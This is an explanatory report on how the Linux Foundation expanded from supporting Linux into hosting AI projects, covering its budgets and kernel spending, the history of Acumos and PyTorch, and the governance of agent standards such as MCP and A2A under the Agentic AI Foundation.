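# The Linux Foundation's expansion from Linux into artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

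## What is the Linux Foundation, and how much of it is still about Linux?

The Linux Foundation is a US trade association that gives collaborative technology projects a legal home, a budget and a staff. Two industry groups formed it in 2007 to support Linux, the free operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991. By 2025 it served nearly 1,500 project communities in fields including cloud computing, car dashboards, film effects and artificial intelligence, and it spent about 3% of its money on the core of Linux.

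Open-source software is code published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Competing companies can therefore share the cost of developing code they all need, and Linux is the best-known result.

### The merger of 2007

Before 2007, two consortia supported Linux. Open Source Development Labs (OSDL) paid Torvalds and a few other leading developers of the kernel, the core of the operating system, so they could stay independent of any one vendor. It also ran legal defences, including a fund for developers facing lawsuits. The Free Standards Group (FSG) wrote the Linux Standard Base, a specification meant to let a program built for one company's version of Linux run on another's. The two groups worked together on standards but were also rivals (LinuxDevices, *Top Linux foundations merge*, 2007).

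The Open Source Development Labs and the Free Standards Group (FSG) signed a merger agreement in January 2007. The merged organization announced its formation on 22 January with eight top-tier "platinum" members: Fujitsu, Hitachi, HP, IBM, Intel, NEC, Novell and Oracle (Linux Foundation, 2007). The two groups had Microsoft in mind as the competitor. *Joining Forces* (2007), written by an FSG director, relays a remark by Jim Zemlin, the new foundation's head, that Linux needed what Microsoft already did well for Windows, which was "to promote, protect and standardize" it.

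OSDL looks like the weaker partner by that point. Galli reported in *OSDL, FSG Merge to Create Linux Foundation* (2007) that it had laid off engineers about six weeks earlier and that its chief executive had resigned, though Zemlin denied that the resignation was related to the merger. The new executive staff came mostly from the FSG, according to Stoughton's *Liaison Report* (2007), a notice to an international standards committee.

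Zemlin has run the Foundation ever since. He had led the FSG for three years, and before that he had been vice president of marketing at Covalent Technologies and a co-founder of Corio, both software companies. He signed the 2025 annual report as executive director, and by June 2026 his title was CEO. He handles the business side, which means finding members, raising money and persuading companies to hand over projects. Torvalds and the other maintainers (the developers who decide which changes enter a project's code) kept control of technical decisions. The 2007 announcement stated that the Foundation "does not build Linux", which matters for the later dispute over its budget.

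### What happens to a donated project

Much of the Foundation's growth has come from companies handing over software they had already written. The most important thing they transfer is the trademark, because anyone may copy open source code, but only the trademark's owner controls who can use the project's name. They usually also transfer the web domains and the online accounts that host the code. They normally keep the copyright in what they wrote, as later contributors do in theirs, and the open source licence stays the same.

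The parties also agree a short charter that fixes the licence and sets up a technical committee. The maintainers keep control of the code. At first they are normally the donor's own employees, and outsiders join them by contributing good work over time. The transfer does not require the donor to give up its lead. A company that keeps paying most of the engineers can keep most of the technical influence, even though it no longer owns the name.

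Projects manage their money separately from their code. A small project may need little beyond the Foundation's shared services, such as lawyers and bookkeeping. A large one can get a hosted foundation, a body inside the Linux Foundation with its own members, budget and board. Companies pay it annual dues based on their membership tier, typically on top of their dues to the Linux Foundation, and the highest tier usually brings a seat on the governing board. That board decides how to spend the dues (on staff, events, marketing and security audits) and leaves the code to the technical committee. Any surplus stays with the project that raised it and goes into its later budgets, according to a note to the accounts in the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2023* (2023).

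Companies put money and engineers into a competitor's invention at the Foundation partly because relying on a project that one company controls can go badly. The companies behind Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, and Redis, a database, both changed to more restrictive licences. Other firms had to continue from copies of the old code under new names, OpenTofu and Valkey, which the Linux Foundation now hosts. If the Foundation holds the trademark from the start, no single company can take the name away. The donor benefits too, because customers are more willing to adopt a tool that its inventor can't take away from them, and rivals' engineers help improve it.

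This is not guaranteed to work. At the time of the merger, Michael Goulde, an analyst at Forrester Research, reminded Galli that the industry had been "down this path before" with efforts to create a vendor-neutral Unix. Goulde thought Linux was different because its licence let anyone develop and use the code, whatever the consortium did.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) became the model for later efforts. In 2015 Google gave this new hosted foundation Kubernetes, software it had written to run programs across many servers. Google's competitors in cloud computing later sold their own Kubernetes services. The Linux Foundation reported that by 2023 the CNCF had more than 820 members and 173 projects. The CNCF has a governing board for members and a technical oversight committee for projects, and in October 2023 it added an advisory board for companies that use the software. FINOS,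 the hosted foundation for finance, adopted the same split between board and committee that year, when its governing board approved a technical oversight committee after a twelve-month pilot.

The AI foundations follow the same plan, from LF Deep Learning in 2018 through the PyTorch Foundation to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which houses standards for AI systems that act through software tools. In the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), Zemlin wrote that the AAIF was "the same kind of moment we saw with Kubernetes", a chance to gather the industry's leaders early and set shared standards. He was expressing a hope, since the AAIF was only weeks old.

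### A trade association

The Linux Foundation is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law. Intellispect, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings, lists it among business leagues and chambers of commerce. A 501(c)(6) has no shareholders and may not pay out profits, but it serves the common business interest of its members, while a charity, or 501(c)(3), has to serve the public. Donors can claim a charitable tax deduction for gifts to a charity but not for gifts to a business league, which has much more freedom to lobby.

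The public still benefits, because anyone can download the code without paying. But the legal form determines whose interests come first when priorities conflict, and the Foundation is open about this. It listed "industry adoption" as part of its mission in a tax filing, and it invites companies on its membership page to "shape markets" and "lower costs". Members who pay for a higher tier also get more of some services, such as tools for deterring patent trolls.

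Companies also have a large majority on the main board. In 2007 Zemlin told Galli that up to five of the 15 directors could be individuals, and that he wanted to be sure "no one exerts undue influence". The board list in the 2025 report has 23 names. Eighteen are listed with a company, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, three are at-large directors, and the other two are Zemlin and the chair, Nithya Ruff. The Foundation can call itself neutral in the sense that no single company comes near a majority.

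### The kernel's share of the money

The Linux Foundation's annual reports have a separate line for the kernel, which gives a rough measure of how far the Foundation has moved from Linux. For 2025 it forecast revenue of $311.34 million and spending of $284.80 million, including $8.41 million for the kernel. That is 2.7% of revenue and 3.0% of spending.

To show the trend, the figures below draw on the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), *Annual Report 2022* (2022) and *Annual Report 2024* (2024), as well as the 2023 report. The 2021 and 2022 reports give kernel spending only as a percentage of total spending, so the dollar amounts for those years are calculated from those percentages.

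| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Kernel ($m) | Kernel, % of spending | Kernel, % of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 177 | 180 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 2022 | 243.6 | 255.0 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 262.6 | 269.0 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 292.2 | 299.7 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 311.3 | 284.8 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

(The 2023 report prints the kernel's share of spending as 2%, but its own dollar amounts give 2.9%.)

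These figures are forecasts that combine the Foundation and its projects. Intellispect reports lower totals from the 2023 tax filing, with revenue of $196.0 million and expenses of $185.2 million, perhaps because some hosted bodies are separate legal entities. The same kernel budget would be about 4.2% of those expenses. The exact percentage depends on which entities are counted, but it is small on any of these figures.

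Critics have focused on the small share of its spending that the Foundation devotes to Linux. The journalist Bryan Lunduke (2023), in *Linux Foundation decreased Linux spending to 3.2% in 2022*, already thought the previous year's 3.4% "absurdly low". Roy Schestowitz of the website Techrights made much the same complaint during the following year's dispute over the accounts, and has repeated it since. Lunduke (2024) made the complaint most fully in *Linux Foundation Drops Linux Spending to Historic Lows in 2024*, pointing out that the kernel's budget was now falling in dollars as well as in percentage terms, and that the Foundation spent nearly three times as much on "corporate operations".

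Lunduke was basically right on the 2024 numbers. He treats the reports' shares of spending as shares of revenue, but this barely changes the result. Kernel spending fell two years in a row, from about $8.2 million to $6.8 million, while revenue grew by a fifth. In 2025 kernel spending rose by 24%, although the Foundation's total spending fell by 5%, and spending on corporate operations dropped to a little under twice kernel spending. Over the whole period from 2021, kernel spending grew by more than a third before inflation, but its share shrank because revenue grew by about three quarters.

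Defenders have two main replies. The first is that the Foundation has never paid most kernel developers. Their salaries come from companies that need Linux to work on their chips, servers or phones. Linux 6.16 alone had 2,057 contributors, and the Foundation's $8.4 million in kernel spending would come to about $4,100 for each of them. The Foundation pays for the things that no single vendor should own. Phoronix's *Linux Foundation Expects Revenues Of $177 Million This Year* (2021) notes that it employs Torvalds and Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer. Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project* describes the kernel budget line as covering coordination, infrastructure and stewardship. Some other Linux work, such as Automotive Grade Linux for cars, has its own project and probably isn't counted in that line.

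The kernel also appears to be actively maintained. *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) reports that it takes in nearly ten changes an hour and has a new release every eight to nine weeks. Carter and Hermansen write for the Foundation, so they are likely to present Linux favorably, but outsiders can easily check the pace of releases.

The other reply is that most of the money is restricted to particular projects. The Foundation spent $181.9 million on "project support" in 2025, or 64% of its spending. A bank that pays dues to FINOS is paying for financial software, and the Foundation can't spend those dues on the kernel. On this view, the percentage has fallen mostly because so many other projects have joined.

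This second reply is valid but incomplete. The reports combine all membership dues and donations into one figure ($133.3 million in 2025), so an outsider can't tell how much of the total the Foundation is free to spend as it likes. Some of it must be unrestricted, and corporate operations still get more than the kernel does. The salaries employers pay are also only a partial answer, because they mostly fund work the employers need themselves. Ruff, the board's chair, wrote in the 2025 report that open source depends "in critical places" on volunteers who may lack security training. She was writing about open source in general, but her point suggests that extra money for shared maintenance would be useful. The charge of abandonment seems too strong, but the more modest complaint, that the Foundation could afford to do more for Linux and has chosen other priorities, is harder to dismiss.

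AI is one of those priorities, but the accounts have no line for AI spending. The Linux Foundation does publish a breakdown of its projects by field. "AI, ML, Data & Analytics" makes up 12% of them, which would be roughly 180 project communities, compared with 23% for cloud computing, 14% for networking and 2% for the kernel. This is a crude measure of AI's share of the foundation's work, because the category includes ordinary data tools and a tiny library counts as much as PyTorch. Kubernetes, which runs a lot of AI, is presumably counted under cloud.

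AI ranks much higher when measured by the attention it gets. Zemlin's letter at the front of the 2025 report opens with AI and is mostly about it, with a single sentence near the end on the state of Linux. He wrote that "we can focus so heavily on AI" because the rest of the Foundation was still growing.

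## How did its AI foundations grow from a telecoms project to PyTorch?

The Linux Foundation's first organisation for AI software, LF Deep Learning, came out of the telecoms industry. It launched on 26 March 2018 at the Open Networking Summit in Los Angeles. The announcement by the Linux Foundation (2018) lists ten founding members: four Chinese technology companies (Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ZTE), along with AT&T, Nokia, Amdocs, Tech Mahindra, Univa and B.Yond. Most ran phone networks or sold equipment, software or services to companies that did. The founders did not include Google or Facebook (now Meta), which had written the two leading tools for building neural networks.

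### Acumos

AT&T and the IT company Tech Mahindra supplied the code for the first project, Acumos. They wanted to make trained AI models easier to reuse. A model usually depends on the tools its author used, so another team may have to recreate that setup to run it. Before the launch, the Linux Foundation described the aim as "an industry standard for making AI applications and models reusable".

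Acumos had its first full release in November 2018. A data scientist built a model with an outside toolkit and uploaded it to an Acumos repository. The platform wrapped the model as a microservice, a small program that other programs can call over a network. The data scientist could keep it private or list it in the Acumos Marketplace, a shared catalogue. Other developers could chain models from the catalogue together in a graphical "design studio", adding tools to translate the data between one model and the next. They could then export the result as a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run, and put it on a public cloud or their own servers (Linux Foundation, 2018).

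In the Linux Foundation's *LF Deep Learning Delivers First Acumos AI Release* (2018), Anthony Goonetilleke of Amdocs, one of the project's backers, predicted that Acumos would be "the de-facto marketplace for machine learning models". But the companies working on it still came mostly from telecoms. Mazin Gilbert, an AT&T vice president, chaired the governing board, and the French operator Orange led the work on uploading models. Ericsson joined in February 2019 and, according to the Linux Foundation (2019), was already using Acumos to work on 5G problems with AT&T and Orange.

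The technical council retired Acumos on 16 June 2022, moving it from the "Graduation" stage to "Emeritus". Nokia, a founding member, proposed the motion. The agenda allotted it ten minutes, and LF AI & Data's *LF AI Foundation Technical Advisory Council (TAC) Meeting Minutes* (2022) record no reason for the decision.

### LF AI and the merger with ODPi

By then the foundation had changed its name twice. It became the LF AI Foundation on 22 May 2019 because it wanted a name that covered AI and machine learning in general. The LF AI Foundation (2019) pointed to its growing list of projects, including Tencent's Angel and Baidu's Elastic Deep Learning. Uber had also contributed Horovod, which spreads model training over many processors.

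ONNX, a more important project, joined the foundation in November 2019. It is a file format that lets developers build a model with one tool and run it with another. The LF AI Foundation (2019) reported that more than 30 companies were actively contributing to its code, including Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Nvidia.

On 26 October 2020 LF AI merged with ODPi to form LF AI & Data. ODPi had started five years earlier to standardise Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data across many servers. The stated reason for the merger was that AI and data depend on each other. LF AI's executive director, Ibrahim Haddad, gave more practical reasons in the Linux Foundation's *New AI & Data Foundation Combines Industry's Fastest-Growing Open Source Developments* (2020). He said LF AI had been adding about a project a month, several of them data projects, and that members would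 save money by supporting one body instead of two.

ODPi added only two projects to LF AI's 20. Egeria lets different companies' tools exchange metadata, which describes what a dataset contains and how people may use it. OpenDS4All provides teaching materials for data science courses. Both kept their own technical governance, but a single Technical Advisory Council now coordinated all 22 projects. Membership grew faster than the project list. LF AI & Data (2020) counted 40 members in December, 22 of which had joined that year, including Databricks, Cloudera and ING Bank. The total also included universities and other nonprofits.

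LF AI & Data has since become a large and very mixed collection. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data* listing showed 72 projects and 54,480 contributors. ONNX alone had 8,039 contributors from 998 organisations, while TonY, a tool for running training jobs that the foundation has archived, had 24 contributors from one organisation. Other projects search or store data, or test models for bias and weaknesses. IBM gave three more in April 2025, as the Linux Foundation's *AI Workflows Get New Open Source Tools to Advance Document Intelligence* (2025) reported. One of them, Docling, is for processing documents. (The listing describes it as a tool for studying endangered languages, apparently a guess from the name.)

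LF AI & Data handles trademarks, legal work, export control filings and publicity for these projects. It also starts standards work, and recently set up a group to write DocLang, a specification for documents meant for AI systems.

### Why Meta gave PyTorch away

PyTorch is a software library for building, training and running neural networks, which developers describe in the programming language Python. During training, PyTorch repeatedly calculates how a small change in each of a network's internal numbers would affect its error, and the developer's program uses the results to adjust those numbers. PyTorch also turns the network's arithmetic into instructions for a particular chip. Each kind of chip needs its own supporting code, so the project's decisions about which code to accept matter a lot to chip makers.

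Researchers at Facebook began PyTorch in 2016 and released it the next year. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) reported that more than 80% of researchers submitting to the major machine learning conferences used it. Google's TensorFlow was its main rival.

On 12 September 2022, Meta moved PyTorch to the Linux Foundation. Soumith Chintala, its lead maintainer at Meta, explained why in the PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch strengthens its governance by joining the Linux Foundation* (2022). Other companies had built whole teams around PyTorch, and Chintala thought a project with so many parties should belong to a broader foundation. PyTorch's business side had also been "fairly unstructured" for a long time.

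Meta also had its own interests in the handover. Yue and Nagle's study, *Igniting Innovation* (2025), reports that Meta and the Linux Foundation had been talking privately for more than two years. Yue and Nagle suggest that sole control was valuable to Meta while nobody knew how companies would make money from AI, but that by 2022 it was worth giving up some control to attract more outside investment. This interpretation fits Meta's promise to keep PyTorch as its main framework, since Meta would benefit from any improvements that outsiders made.

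The PyTorch Foundation's first governing board had representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia (Linux Foundation, 2022). AMD and Nvidia compete in chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing. When Google joined, it said it would keep investing in its own frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Daneshyan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "open source co-opetition" for this mix of cooperation and rivalry.

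PyTorch got its own foundation instead of joining LF AI & Data, which already existed to host AI software. Haddad was the new foundation's first executive director. Meta and its partners probably wanted a board and budget devoted to PyTorch.

As in the Linux Foundation's other hosted foundations, the board makes the business decisions and leaves releases, features and technical direction to the maintainers. Chintala wrote that a maintainer's role was often tied to the individual rather than the employer. In principle, then, an engineer who leaves Meta can stay a maintainer. The project also wrote down its previously informal maintainer hierarchy and process for settling disputes.

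In practice the two sides overlap. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes board members as contributing to the technical roadmap and getting early access to features. Linux Foundation staff also told Yue and Nagle that issues such as support for different chips came before the board. For the companies on this board, whether to support a competitor's chip is both a technical and a commercial question.

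### Who writes the code

The best evidence on PyTorch's independence also comes from Yue and Nagle. They used email addresses and online profiles to identify the employers of people who made commits (sets of changes to the code) in the project's public record. From the project's start up to 2024, Meta employees made 71% of the commits and other companies' employees made 18%. Meta's true share may be a bit higher, since some of its staff could have used personal email addresses.

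A seat on the board depends little on how much code a company writes. Between April 2020 and September 2023, Quansight, a data science company with no seat, made 3,703 commits, almost as many as Nvidia. Hugging Face, which runs a popular catalogue of AI models, made 12 commits in the same period and joined the board in August 2023.

Yue and Nagle tracked 4,138 contributors month by month to see what changed after the handover. The table shows the percentage of each group who made at least one commit in an average month, calculated from their regression results. The middle period starts when Meta and the Linux Foundation had agreed on the move in principle and begun to recruit other companies.

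| Contributors | Apr 2020 – Mar 2022 | Apr – Sep 2022 | Oct 2022 – Sep 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| Chip makers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Other companies | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| No known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Participation by chip makers' employees roughly doubled, while participation by cloud providers and app developers didn't change much. Yue and Nagle report the chip makers' increase as 47% because they divide by the later rate instead of the earlier one.

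Their explanation is what economists call the hold-up problem. A chip maker has to write code that fits closely with PyTorch's internals, and while Meta had sole control, it could have dropped support for that chip after the work was done. An app developer faced less risk because it depends only on PyTorch's public interface, which is unlikely to change much. Google counts as a chip maker here because nearly all its commits helped PyTorch run on Google's own AI chips. Nvidia was the one chip maker whose contributions didn't rise, but it had already been contributing for years.

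ChatGPT came out shortly after the handover and could have made chip makers more interested in AI generally, so Yue and Nagle also looked at TensorFlow, which stayed under Google's control. Chip makers' participation there did not rise relative to that of other companies, so general excitement about AI can't easily explain the result. Chip makers may still have backed PyTorch because it was winning. The study also covers only one case, and Nagle's lab receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, though the paper states that neither had any role in the research.

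The overall gain was small because Meta's participation, which had risen before the announcement, then fell sharply and offset much of the increase from outside the company. Some of Meta's experienced contributors stopped just before the move became public. Yue and Nagle do not claim that the handover caused the drop in Meta's participation, since Meta chose the timing and may have been planning to cut back anyway.

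Meta also kept some practical control. It ran its own products on the newest version of PyTorch, and the public code was technically a copy of a repository inside the company. As a result, outside maintainers could approve a change, but only Meta employees could "land" it, the final step that puts it into the code. Yue and Nagle report that this was still true in July 2024, almost two years after the handover. They rely on the project's documentation and a maintainer's blog post from 2021, so the practice may have changed without the documentation being updated.

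PyTorch also depends on a few large companies to pay for its testing. Every proposed change has to go through automated tests on many kinds of hardware. In a PyTorch Foundation review (2026), Luca Antiga, who chairs the technical advisory council, said these tests cost over $1.5 million a month. Over a year, that is more than twice the Linux Foundation's kernel budget. Meta and Amazon paid the most, followed by Nvidia and AMD, and the council was looking for ways to spread the cost. Antiga works for Lightning AI, a smaller company, so Meta does not hold every senior technical post.

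PyTorch is therefore only partly independent. Meta can no longer take back the name or set the business strategy alone, which seems to have been enough to reassure chip makers. But the project would be in serious trouble if Meta withdrew its engineers.

### From one project to six

In May 2025 the PyTorch Foundation became an umbrella foundation and added vLLM and DeepSpeed. Ray followed in September. Meta's Helion and Hugging Face's Safetensors joined in 2026. PyTorch and these five projects cover most of the work between writing a model and serving it to users.

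| Project | What it does |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | Defines, trains and runs models |
| Helion | Helps engineers write fast code for AI chips |
| DeepSpeed | Splits the training of a large model across many processors |
| Ray | Spreads data processing, training and the running of models over many machines |
| Safetensors | Stores a trained model in a file |
| vLLM | Runs a trained model for many users at once |

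Helion translates a developer's code into Triton, a lower-level language for programming graphics chips, and tunes the result automatically, as Helion's creators explained at a PyTorch Foundation (2025) event. The consultancy Futurum Group's *Can PyTorch Foundation's Multi-Project Strategy Reinvent Open Source AI?* describes Safetensors as a fast format that gives attackers fewer ways to attack. The added security is useful because people routinely download models from strangers.

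On 11 February 2026, Mark Collier, a founder of the cloud software project OpenStack, replaced Matt White as executive director of the PyTorch Foundation. White had held the job for nearly two years. Under the division of work described in the foundation's *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026), Collier runs the finances, membership, staff and events, while White is responsible for technical strategy as chief technology officer. White also became the Linux Foundation's global CTO of AI.

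By then the foundation had 33 members, nearly double the earlier number. It has since added more, including Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI and joined at the top tier in October (PyTorch Foundation, 2026).

White and Collier want to bring in projects from every layer of AI software. In The Stack's *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation*, White argued that putting projects under one foundation gives large companies enough confidence to start investing in them. White also works with the Agentic AI Foundation.

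Hardware support is still a large part of the work. Simpson (2026) reports in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* that PyTorch had three releases in the third quarter of 2026 and added early support for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Developers also got vLLM to run Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as fast per chip on AMD's MI355X as on Nvidia's B300, which is useful for AMD and for anyone who wants an alternative to Nvidia.

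### Why PyTorch succeeded where Acumos did not

Nobody seems to have studied Acumos and PyTorch side by side, so any explanation of their different outcomes is partly inference. The most likely one is that PyTorch was already a success when it joined the foundation. It had 2,400 contributors, and Meta had assigned hundreds of engineers to it. Acumos's code, by contrast, became available for download on the day LF Deep Learning launched. A foundation can reassure companies about software they already depend on, but it's much harder to make them depend on something new. ONNX also fits this explanation, since many companies were working on it before it moved to the foundation.

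Companies also had stronger reasons to work on PyTorch than on Acumos. Collier told The Stack that "nobody wants to ship a new GPU accelerator without support in PyTorch and vLLM". A chip maker that stays away from PyTorch risks losing sales, whereas a telecoms company could ignore Acumos and keep running models in its own way. The Acumos Marketplace also needed people to upload models before it had many users, but users had little reason to come until it had many models.

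The idea of a shared catalogue was sound, since Hugging Face later built a very popular one. Acumos may have been too tied to telecoms to attract the researchers who were publishing models, though it could have been retired for other reasons, such as AT&T losing interest.

If this explanation is right, the Linux Foundation deserves little credit for PyTorch's popularity, because Meta and the early contributors had already made it popular by 2022. The foundation deserves more credit for the extra work from chip makers, who had been more hesitant to contribute when Meta was in charge.

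## How did the standards for AI agents come under its roof, and who controls them?

Many of the Linux Foundation's newest AI projects are for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. An agent that plans a business trip might need a calendar, an expenses system and an airline's booking service, which may all expect requests in different formats. Without a common standard, developers need a separate connector for every pairing of application and service. Ten applications and twenty services would need 200 connectors, but with a common standard, each application and service only has to support that standard.

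The Foundation hosts two leading standards for AI agents. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, connects agents to one another.

### How MCP and A2A work

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant a question about the company's software. The assistant contains an MCP client, and the company's document store has an MCP server, a program that offers tools to clients. With the kind of search tool that the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* uses as its example, the exchange goes like this:

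1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the name of each tool, a description of it and the inputs it needs.
2. The assistant gives this list to the AI model along with the employee's question. The model chooses a tool, say `search_docs`, and writes the search terms.
3. The client sends a `tools/call` request containing the tool's name and the search terms.
4. The server runs the search and returns the result. The assistant passes it to the model, which answers the question or chooses another tool.

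The model never contacts the server itself, so the application can block a call or ask the user for permission first.

A2A connects an agent to another agent, which posts an "agent card" listing its abilities and address. Other agents use the card to decide which tasks to send it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how this works on Huawei's phones, where the built-in assistant can have WeChat send a message or start a call. A tool usually performs one defined operation, whereas an agent can work out how to do a task and may belong to a different company. A single job can use both protocols, with one agent handing over a task through A2A and the other using MCP to look something up.

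### From two projects to ten

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, with support from more than 100 companies (Linux Foundation, 2025). AGNTCY joined the foundation on 29 July. Cisco had released it in March as a set of tools for finding agents, checking their identities, passing messages between them and monitoring what they do (Linux Foundation, 2025). In August, IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A.

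MCP came later, on 9 December 2025, when the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) with three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, which it had released in November 2024. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, an open source agent designed to run on the user's own computer. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for text files in which developers leave instructions for coding agents. More than 60,000 open source projects and agent frameworks already used AGENTS.md, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

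MCP was also already a success, much more like PyTorch in 2022 than Acumos in 2018. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it, and developers were downloading its software kits 97 million times a month.

On 17 August 2026, the Linux Foundation moved A2A from its general portfolio into the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), alongside MCP. The AAIF announced four more projects on 22 October, bringing the total to ten. The descriptions below are based on the AAIF's *Projects* list and its announcements.

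| Project | What it does | In the AAIF |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects AI applications to tools and data | from Dec 2025 |
| goose | Carries out tasks as an agent, using any language model | from Dec 2025 |
| AGENTS.md | Gives coding agents instructions for a project | from Dec 2025 |
| agentgateway | Manages traffic between agents, models and tools | by Aug 2026 |
| A2A | Lets agents find one another and hand over tasks | from Aug 2026 |
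| Agent Router | Connects applications to models and controls their access and usage | by Oct 2026 |
| Agent Skills | Packages expertise that an agent can load when it needs it | from Oct 2026 |
| Open Responses | Gives different companies' models a common request format | from Oct 2026 |
| OpenEnv | Provides environments for training agents | from Oct 2026 |
| OpenSandbox | Runs agents and their code in isolation | from Oct 2026 |

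Membership grew even faster. The launch announcement lists 49 members, and there were 146 by 24 February 2026, 190 by 18 May and 305 by 22 October. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) gives the AAIF's own starting figure as fewer than 40, which doesn't match the launch list. Of the 58 members that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed as new in October, 18 joined free of charge, including the US standards agency NIST and the Mozilla Corporation.

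Some agent standards are still outside the AAIF. AGNTCY and the Agent Name Service are separate Linux Foundation projects. The Foundation took in the Agent Name Service on 10 November 2026 with the support of eleven organisations. The service gives an agent a name based on a web domain, using the same address system and certificates as ordinary websites, so other agents can check that an agent claiming to work for a bank comes from the bank's domain. AGNTCY's directory already supports these checks (Linux Foundation).

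Some of the work on agent identity overlaps. AGNTCY has its own identity tools, A2A has had cryptographically signed agent cards since March 2026, and the AAIF has a working group on identity and trust. These may turn out to fit together, but having the same host doesn't guarantee that they will become a single standard.

### What the dues buy

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has four levels of membership. The prices below, from its membership page, are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other companies must also join the Linux Foundation, which costs another $5,000 to $20,000.

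| Level | Dues | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board and one on the Technical Committee |
| Gold | $200,000 | A say in electing someone to a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can nominate people for committees, but has no reserved board seat |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities and governments) | Free | No vote |

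The founding companies hold all eight Platinum places: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together they pay $2.8 million at list price. The price list gives no period, but the Linux Foundation's hosted foundations normally charge by the year, so the fees are probably annual.

Gold members probably pay the AAIF more in total than Platinum members do. The AAIF had 18 Gold members at launch and has since announced at least 29 more. If none has left and all pay the list price, they pay $9.4 million, over three times the Platinum total. They share one board seat, which Zhong Wu of Shopify has held since January 2026. Each Platinum member has its own seat and pays less than twice as much as a Gold member.

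David Nalley of AWS chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's board, and a Google manager is the treasurer. The foundation's *Governing Board* page listed nobody from Block in July 2026, although Block still had its seat on the Technical Committee. Manik Surtani, Block's head of open source at the launch, had by then become the foundation's chief technology officer, which may explain Block's absence from the page.

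The Technical Committee reviews proposals for new projects. Anthropic's representative chairs it and Microsoft's is co-chair, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Seven working groups cover subjects such as security and payments by agents. All paying members can take part. Only Platinum and Gold members chaired the groups at first, but Silver members are now eligible to chair them too.

In April 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page promised companies in the top tier, Platinum, "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". By October the page offered them "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy. The price and the guaranteed board seat stayed the same, so the wording seems to have changed more than the members' power.

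### How a proposal gets into MCP

None of these board seats comes with a vote on MCP. The Model Context Protocol blog (2025) explained when Anthropic donated the protocol that the board handles investments and the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction. PyTorch formally has the same division.

Specification Enhancement Proposal 991 (SEP-991) shows how the technical side works. It deals with how a server identifies an MCP client that asks for access on someone's behalf. With OAuth, the usual system for granting one program access to an account in another, developers often register their application with each service in advance. But MCP clients constantly connect to servers that their developers have never heard of.

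MCP already let clients register on the spot, but servers then had to store an ever-growing list of clients and trust the details each one supplied. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed that a client instead identify itself with a web address. The server fetches a small file from that address. The file contains the client's name and the addresses where the server may send a login code. The server checks that the details match, decides whether to trust the domain, and asks the user for consent.

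This doesn't stop every kind of impersonation. A malicious program on the user's computer can present a genuine client's web address and intercept the code, while the consent screen shows the genuine client's name. Carleton and Parecki acknowledged this and left a full solution for later.

They filed the proposal on 7 July 2025. Later that month, MCP's maintainers introduced a formal process in which anyone can submit a proposal on the code-sharing site GitHub and maintainers decide which ones to review and sponsor (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Core Maintainers, who are responsible for the whole specification, vote on proposals. SEP-991 passed, and its method became the recommended option, while on-the-spot registration was reduced to an allowed one. The change came out in the specification of 25 November 2025 (Parecki, 2025).

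The decision came two weeks before the AAIF existed, so its board can't have had any say in it. MCP kept the same process afterwards. Submitting a proposal is free, though it helps to have an employer that pays for the work. Paul Carleton works for Anthropic and is now a Core Maintainer. Aaron Parecki works for Okta, which sells login systems, and is also writing the internet standard behind the proposal. That standard was still a draft in November 2026 (Parecki and Smith (2026), *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*).

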